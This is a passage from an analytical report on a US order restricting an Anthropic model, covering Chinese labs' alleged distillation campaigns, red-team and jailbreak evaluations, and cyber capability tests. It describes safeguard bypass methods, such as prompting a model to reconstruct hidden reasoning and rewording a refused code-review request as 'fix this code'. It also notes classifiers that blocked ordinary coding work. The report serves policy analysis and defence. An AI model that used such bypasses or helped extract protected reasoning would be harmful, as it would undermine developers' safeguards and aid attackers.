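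| Distillation | Yes, through the copy | Only to extract hidden reasoning | Yes, for the copying laboratory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft of weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for staff rather than users | Yes |

### How distillation works

A model's answers reflect some of what it learned in training. A developer can therefore send a strong model thousands of questions, keep the best answers, and train a weaker model to imitate them. Engineers call the strong model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

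Distillation is common and usually uncontroversial. Companies use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do something similar, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The dispute is about laboratories that copy a competitor's model without permission, often through fake accounts.

A useful dataset can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers also warned that relying too much on distillation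 could stifle original work.

Larger laboratories use the teacher in four ways, according to CNAS. They have it write new training material, because the internet holds a limited amount of good text. They collect its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before an answer, so that the student learns the method as well as the result. They have it find duplicates and subtle mistakes in their own data. They also use it to grade the student's attempts at hard problems during training, since only a strong model can judge, for example, whether a large program has been correctly converted from one programming language to another.

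Developers often hide the chain of thought to make copying harder, and distillers use something like a jailbreak to recover it. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and prompted Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

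Other requests can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A classifier for malware or pathogens isn't designed to block such a prompt. It becomes a sign of copying when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

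Anthropic reports that distilled models can acquire dangerous skills without the original model's safeguards, which would make distillation a security problem as well as a commercial one. In its own research, the company found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning ability carries over. It gave no figures for the size of this effect. If the effect is large, a laboratory could acquire dangerous capabilities without asking the original model about dangerous subjects.

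### Anthropic's allegations

Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories get around its regional ban through proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, when it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, it wrote to the leaders of the US Senate banking committee about Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) puts the letter's figures at 28.8 million exchanges and about 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic published new findings about seven laboratories.

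| Laboratory | Exchanges, published in February | Exchanges, published in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
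| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought transcripts from resellers |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's traffic seems to have grown after Anthropic complained to the Senate. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the June letter, about 122 million would have come after 5 June, unless Anthropic changed how it counts. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

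Some exchanges, though, served purposes other than producing training examples. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers through 5,380 accounts and showed the customers Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but it also used Claude to run its service. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba had Claude help build software for its own research.

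Outsiders cannot check most of these claims. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also observed MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Such evidence is much stronger than a similarity between two models' answers, but Anthropic holds it, competes with the companies it accuses, and has long lobbied for the chip controls that it says distillation undermines.

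Other sources provide supporting evidence. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. Google has documented a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting its model's reasoning. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* cites tests by a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These tests are weaker evidence of deliberate copying, because models can pick up such answers from text that other people have posted online.

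Cheung also found that Chinese military researchers had published work on distilling Western models. In one paper, members of an army unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code nearly as well. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, carried by MyJoyOnline, found military researchers training domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The papers show that an army can benefit from a US model without continuing access to it, although GPT-3.5 is an old model and summarising code is a modest task.

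### The advisory of 8 September

In a memo of 23 April, the White House also accused actors based mainly in China of distilling US models on an industrial scale. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's report covers all of these companies except StepFun, and also covers Xiaomi and SenseTime.

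SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The companies targeted versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's claim that it trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

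The agencies' boldest claim, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, was that the campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy for developing AI. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* contrasts with government direction. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

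Some of the advisory repeats what companies had already published, including MiniMax's 24-hour switch and the networks of tens of thousands of accounts, so it provides less independent confirmation than readers might expect from three agencies. But the agencies also described campaigns against several developers' models, which no single company could observe in full.

In a claim that bears directly on the June order, the agencies wrote that Moonshot had used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released in July. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then from 1 July, so Moonshot must have worked fast and could probably have used the data only in the last stages of training. Anthropic's account is hard to compare with the agencies'. It said the September campaigns targeted its older Opus models, but mentioned one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.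 It also said that Zhipu had tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the safeguards degraded its results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

### The Chinese replies

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted against Chinese companies. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

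The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard. In July, it had said that many US companies distilled Chinese models, as Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports. Some critics also point out that US developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted books and articles. These are fair replies to anyone who calls distillation itself theft. But they do not answer the charge of using fake accounts and stolen payment cards, since a US company needs neither to download an open-weight Chinese model and train on its answers.

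Chinese officials conceded a little more in private talks in Chengdu in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

Chinese commentators tend to see a commercial motive. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as calling Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic would benefit if its rivals lost access to its models' answers, which is a reason to check its evidence but does not make that evidence false.

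### How much the copying matters

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has measured how much they gain from distillation. CNAS says that training the same Chinese model twice, once with distilled data and once without, would settle the question. But outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is not enough, because Chinese models may do relatively well in science and programming either because those skills are the easiest to copy or because their developers care about them most.

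The volume of data suggests that the gain could be considerable. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI put the dataset of worked examples used to fine-tune DeepSeek's R1 model at about 6.4 billion tokens. Much of the copied text may be repetitive or useless, however, so the comparison shows only that the laboratories had a large amount of text to select from. CNAS adds that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to make this effort if they gained nothing from it.

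Experts disagree about how far distillation explains China's progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House select committee on China that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories make genuine innovations. Cheung, who is very critical of the practice, calls its role important but not decisive. The agencies therefore claim more than the public evidence supports when they use the word "core".

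Even a moderate gain from distillation would matter if it included dangerous skills. Distillation also gives some support to a rule wider than a ban on China. Most of Moonshot's fraudulent accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a rule against all foreign persons would at least have covered the countries where they claimed to be. But distillers also use credentials stolen from legitimate companies, and they can pose as Americans. They behave very differently from most foreign customers. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged roughly 850 exchanges a day each.

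Distillation is also a poor explanation for the June order as Lutnick wrote it. He restricted Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and Mythos 5, which Anthropic has found no attempts to distill. He let foreign users keep using the Opus models, which Alibaba was copying on a much larger scale.

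## Whether a new model's safeguards can be bypassed

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it accepted that someone would eventually get past some of the model's safeguards, so a weak version of Premise 2 is easy to accept. But the security argument depends on a stronger version, in which criminals or hostile intelligence services can get seriously dangerous help from the model with the resources they have.

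### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Much cybersecurity work is dual-use, meaning that both attackers and defenders do it, so a developer has to decide how much of it to block. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains the model's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Installing security patches | Allow it, with some false alarms |
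| Low-risk dual use | Finding a flaw that other tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| High-risk dual use | Writing code that exploits a flaw | Block it |
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |

The request to exploit the hospital's software is high-risk dual use. A security tester might make the same request with the hospital's permission, but Anthropic blocks such requests until it can better identify authorized testers.

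Anthropic blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. These requests make up the safety margin, which overlaps heavily with low-risk dual use. An attacker who fools the classifier slightly will probably only get help with a request in this margin, and has to fool it much more thoroughly to get a working exploit.

Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests within the safety margin or, sometimes, for requests that could be either defensive or harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop. Anthropic usually rates these as low to moderate severity because an attacker can do only one thing with them. A universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour.

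Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak sets no numerical threshold, so two testers could disagree about whether they had found one. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses a stricter test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber or biology. The industry is still working on a common definition. Agreeing on one is among the aims of the severity framework that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own severity ratings in November.

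The dispute over Amazon's finding is partly about how to grade the bypass. Anthropic calls it minor, a borderline case that gave access only to routine defensive work. If Fox Business was right that it opened up the stronger model's full cyber abilities, the bypass was universal.

The known facts don't fully fit either description. Amazon's researchers mostly got the model to find vulnerabilities, which is low-risk work if other tools can find them too. But Fable 5 also produced code showing how to exploit one of them, and Anthropic itself lists exploit development as high-risk. Anthropic replies that weaker models could write the same code. That is relevant to premise 3, but it does not show that the safeguard worked. A better defence is that a demonstration of a flaw is not a usable weapon, a distinction Anthropic had included in its policy by September. With either defence, Anthropic is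 both setting the rules and judging how serious a breach of them is.

### Testing before and just after release

The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and other testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in thousands of hours of attacks before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. The safeguards were also substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanied the launch, concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

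Anthropic reported these results, and it had a product to sell. But it named two governments among its testers, and either could have contradicted its account. Amazon's success in bypassing the safeguards within two days of the launch is consistent with the results, unless the technique was much broader than Anthropic says. Testers who find no universal jailbreak can still miss many smaller gaps.

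Other researchers quickly found some of those gaps. The security firm 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on the new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 11 worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. This is a large improvement in one generation. Hall treats 11 as a minimum because the shutdown ended the testing early. The count is also a poor guide to how the model will do against new techniques, because old ones mainly show whether a developer has learned from past attacks.

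Another researcher publicly claimed a jailbreak in June. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined the examples and said Fable 5 had not written some of the answers. Presumably the classifiers had passed those requests to the weaker model. Anthropic said the other answers contained only general information that was already public. It also reviewed recent use more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous material. In such cases, a tester may get a model to stop refusing, and post the alarming result, without having defeated the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

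*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested the models more systematically. The researchers took 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and made hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get answers. Three other AI models then reviewed each apparent success, and a majority vote determined whether it was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Simple disguises hardly ever worked, but attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded more often, and the researchers thought the remaining weakness was larger than the overall totals suggested. The results for adaptive attacks are more relevant to premise 2 because a determined attacker will adapt.

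### The classifier added in June

Anthropic says the classifier it trained while the models were offline blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate may protect less than it seems to. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a long run of blocked requests from one account should attract attention. The figure also applies only to the technique that Amazon had already found, and nobody can measure a block rate for techniques not yet invented.

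According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" even before this repair. Infosecurity Magazine later attributed the phrase directly to CAISI, but its source was Anthropic's post.

Anthropic admitted that its new classifier raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. False alarms can easily outnumber correct detections because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier stops every harmful request but also 1% of harmless ones. It will stop about 100 harmless requests for every harmful one.

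Some users thought Fable 5 was less intelligent when it returned in July than before they lost access. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking firm soon found that the model had not changed, but a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

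Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give a weapons developer significant help and that its classifiers could not yet separate dangerous questions from ordinary ones. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August, a new classifier cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could then ask Fable 5 about their lab results, but they still could not get its help with professional work in virology, toxicology or drug development.

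By September, Anthropic had also relaxed its restrictions on cyber requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that any user may ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, but not in compiled programs, where the search is more often a step towards an attack. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained in June by bypassing the safeguards would therefore probably not require a jailbreak today.

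### How long safeguards hold against experts

AISI has published some of the best evidence on other models. Its testers have found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined, according to Computer Weekly. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours across several generations of models. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier.

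Companies have made uneven progress in preventing jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of AISI's red team (staff who act as attackers) said that the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours. On subjects that companies guard less closely, his team needed about ten minutes. Companies have concentrated on a few severe dangers, so a model that gives offensive answers soon after launch may still be well defended against requests for help with weapons.

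Testers have bypassed the safeguards of even the better-defended models within a working day. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Three months earlier, AISI had announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AISI also reported, in a review of its year, that its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological dangers had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. AISI tells developers about the problems it finds so that they can fix them.

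An intelligence service can easily spare six hours of expert work. A criminal would probably need longer, because AISI's testers are unusually skilled and, since they work with the developers, presumably don't have to worry about losing their accounts. A real attacker has to experiment on a system that records the attempts. Monitoring is a limited obstacle for a well-organised attacker, though. Alibaba replaced thousands of banned accounts with others.

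### Universal jailbreaks since June

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or its successors. Anthropic knew of none as of 30 June. A month later, FAR.AI reported an independent test of Fable 5 and three other models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components, used software to recombine them into new attacks, and ran several hundred thousand prompts on chemical, biological, cyber and other dangers. It then estimated how much an attacker using the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak of each model.

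Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and it estimated that breaking either would cost more than $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300. An attacker could get harmful information from Grok in every domain tested for $58, or in cybersecurity alone for $24. These figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks, and for some models an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 is also a minimum, since the testers stopped without finding a successful attack. They probably used the version of Fable 5 that returned in July, in which case their result covers the new classifier and is only indirect evidence about the model Lutnick restricted.

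The system card for Fable 5.1 describes three outside tests of that model.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two dual-use questions |

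Trajectory Labs spent about 12 times as long on Fable 5.1 as AISI had needed for OpenAI's chatbot. The comparison is rough, because the teams differed and a working exploit is much harder to obtain than hacking tips. But the testers got a working exploit in four sessions, each time by combining Fable 5.1's help with that of a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic does not count this as a break of Fable 5.1's safeguards, since its policy allows the individual requests, but the exploit would be just as useful to an attacker. Testing only one model can miss this danger, and restricting only the strongest model can fail to prevent it.

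Anthropic wrote in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but in September it wrote that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or another recent model, Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to use, and works on a model that gives attackers much more help than other tools do. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find might not qualify, so the September statement does not rule one out, though nothing suggests that Anthropic knows of one.

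The safeguards of at least one later leading model have certainly failed. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model gave harmful help in response to only 0.3% of direct requests, but a single short bypass raised the rate to as much as 99.4%, across every type of threat they tried. That easily meets FAR.AI's definition of universal. A model that refuses almost all direct requests may therefore still have little resistance to attack.

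### Would the order's standard stop every release?

Anthropic predicted that the order's standard would halt new frontier releases, but this is hard to test because Lutnick never said what the standard was. If it required that nobody be able to find a jailbreak, Anthropic seems to have been right, because AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quoted an Axios report that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, and doubted that Fable 5 would return soon.

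The model returned on 1 July with safeguards that were still imperfect. Officials had reportedly demanded unbreakable safeguards in the first talks, but they accepted a repair of the known fault and promises about future ones. So the government did not hold to the strictest standard for long. Anthropic's prediction also assumes that officials would apply that standard to every frontier model. They could have applied it only to models with abilities like Mythos's, and let developers release weaker models to the public and stronger ones to vetted customers. That would still have restricted companies severely, since they compete mainly on their strongest models.

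A defender of the order can reply to Anthropic that if nobody can build reliable safeguards, the most dangerous models should stay off the market, and that the test is not wrong just because every company would fail it. Anthropic accepts much of this reasoning. It gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners and blocked most of biology in Fable 5 because its classifiers were not yet precise enough. It kept this division in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a guarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for approved organisations. The company and the government therefore disagreed about how much imperfection to tolerate, and neither held that safeguards must be perfect or that they don't matter.

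A sensible standard would compare the money and time a bypass takes with the harm it makes possible. By that standard, Fable 5's safeguards were probably good enough to deter most ordinary criminals, who could break Grok 4.5 for the price of a meal. They may also have stopped some better-equipped attackers. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber skills and moved to models with weaker protection. But a hostile intelligence service could easily spend far more than $14,000 and 74 hours, and nobody has published a test of Fable 5 on that scale. Officials had good reason to think such a service might eventually succeed, but the same concern applied to every other leading model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 turned out to be far easier to break.

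## Whether a bypass gives attackers anything new

An intelligence service that broke Fable 5's safeguards would gain only the abilities that its existing tools did not already give it. Premise 1 is about how much harm the unguarded model could help people do, and the evidence for it is good. Premise 3 is about how much of that help they could not get elsewhere, and it depends heavily on which bypass officials had in mind.

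### What the unguarded model can do

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so tests of Mythos 5 show roughly what an attacker would get from a complete bypass of Fable 5. Most published figures are for an earlier version, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 did only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but far better than Opus 4.8, the model that takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block a request.

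After finding a flaw in a program, an attacker still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the target do something it shouldn't, and often has to combine several exploits to reach anything valuable. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, called Anthropic's model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days*, the flaws it found included a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Carlini's team also asked models to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

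Almost all of those 181 exploits used the same two flaws, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for the model. The notes give the success rate as 72.4%, which implies 250 attempts. When the researchers removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still made partial progress most of the time, but it achieved full code execution, the ability to run any program on the target, in only 4.4% of attempts.

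Even so, Anthropic's staff worried more about the model exploiting flaws than about it finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and chain these into a complete attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on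 average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also became the first model to complete AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

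These networks were easier targets than many real ones. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and local councils probably have weak defences, so premise 1 holds even on this cautious reading. The model might also help with biological weapons, but Amazon's finding concerned only software.

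### Measuring capability gain

A bypass of a dangerous model does not necessarily make an attacker more dangerous. What matters for premise 3 is the capability gain:

capability gain = what the attacker can do with the jailbroken model − what the attacker can do with the best available substitute

The first term covers only what the bypass unlocks, which may be a small part of what the model can do. The second depends on the attacker. An amateur's best substitute may be a free model from the internet, while an intelligence service also has its own experts and tools, so it gains little from simple help.

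A joint British and American test in July gives a rough idea of how much more a bypass might give attackers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with leading US models whose outer safeguards the testers had switched off. Besides The Last Ones, the testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the US models' average score on ExploitBench.

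| Model | Average steps in The Last Ones, out of 32 | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Leading US models, safeguards off | 28.5 | 76% |

The US models achieved full code execution on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. A universal jailbreak of one of these US models would therefore have given most attackers a large capability gain in July. A bypass that helped only with the first ten steps of the network attack would have given them nothing, since Kimi K3 could usually get further than that. (The steps are not equally hard, so the subtraction is only a rough guide.)

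### Anthropic's comparison of models

Anthropic argued that Amazon's bypass fell into the harmless category, and tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report to show it. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and named Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic found that all eight of the other models it listed could also reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had demonstrated:

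- its own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, so if it could write the exploit, the task was not hard. Kimi K2.7 matters because it comes from a Chinese company, and a US order against Fable 5 does not keep anyone from using it.

Anthropic ran this comparison itself, while it was trying to get its best product back on the market. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon has published Amazon's report, and Anthropic did not disclose the prompts, the number of vulnerabilities or how often each model succeeded. A model that finds a flaw once in 50 tries "could" find it, but is a much worse substitute than one that finds it every time. It is also unclear whether the testers told the other models where to look.

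There is some outside support. About 100 security professionals had signed an open letter to the Commerce Secretary by 15 June. The letter named several of the same models as able to review code in a similar way, but most of the signatories had not seen Amazon's report. The newsletter Resilient Cyber wrote that Amazon's own tests had found the same behaviour in every frontier model it tried, including Amazon's. That would be much stronger evidence, because Amazon made the original finding, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

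Even if every result is right, Anthropic's comparison covers only the flaws Amazon used, which seem to have been fairly easy to find. Some were already public, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Testing the technique at its most dangerous would require code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and nobody has published such a test. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers nothing new, but much weaker evidence that the technique couldn't give them anything new.

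### Katie Moussouris's review

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic asked to read it. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In an Atlantic article that Willison quotes, she said Anthropic was not paying her. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

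According to Luta Security's post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". The researchers took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

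The test scripts Moussouris mentions and the exploit demonstration Anthropic mentions may be the same thing, because a programmer usually has to try the original attack again to check that a fix works.

In her view, this was not a bypass. Defenders routinely find flaws, fix them and test the fixes, and helping with this is a model's most valuable security work. She argued that nobody could meaningfully remove the behaviour, and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. The classifier that Anthropic added two weeks later suggests that she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique but right about the harm to ordinary coding work.

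The main objection is that a repair reveals where the flaw was. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that the model had to find the vulnerabilities before it could fix them, so an attacker could use the same request to look for ways in. Suppose a hospital runs open-source software. A thief could paste the code into Fable 5, ask for a fix, and use the changed lines to find a flaw that the hospital has not fixed.

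The day before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic researchers Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch "provides a roadmap to the bug", and that attackers use it against the many systems whose owners have not yet installed the patch. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for six releases, for only about $1,000 each.

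So Moussouris's claim that the requests were purely defensive is too strong. The same requests can help attackers and defenders, and the model cannot distinguish between them. But the Firefox experiment also supports her opposition to the order. It used an open-weight model, which suggests that by then attackers with a patch did not need Fable 5 to exploit the flaw that the patch fixed.

The open letter, which Moussouris also signed, makes a broader and less well-supported claim, that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws and turning them into weapons, but "not uniquely good". This seems fair about the sort of flaw-finding in Amazon's report, but it describes exploit-writing poorly. Mythos Preview was far ahead of Opus 4.6 at exploiting the Firefox flaws, and a month after the letter, Kimi K3 was still far behind the US models on the Chrome ones.

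### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic's severity framework, which it first outlined when the controls ended, scores each one on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
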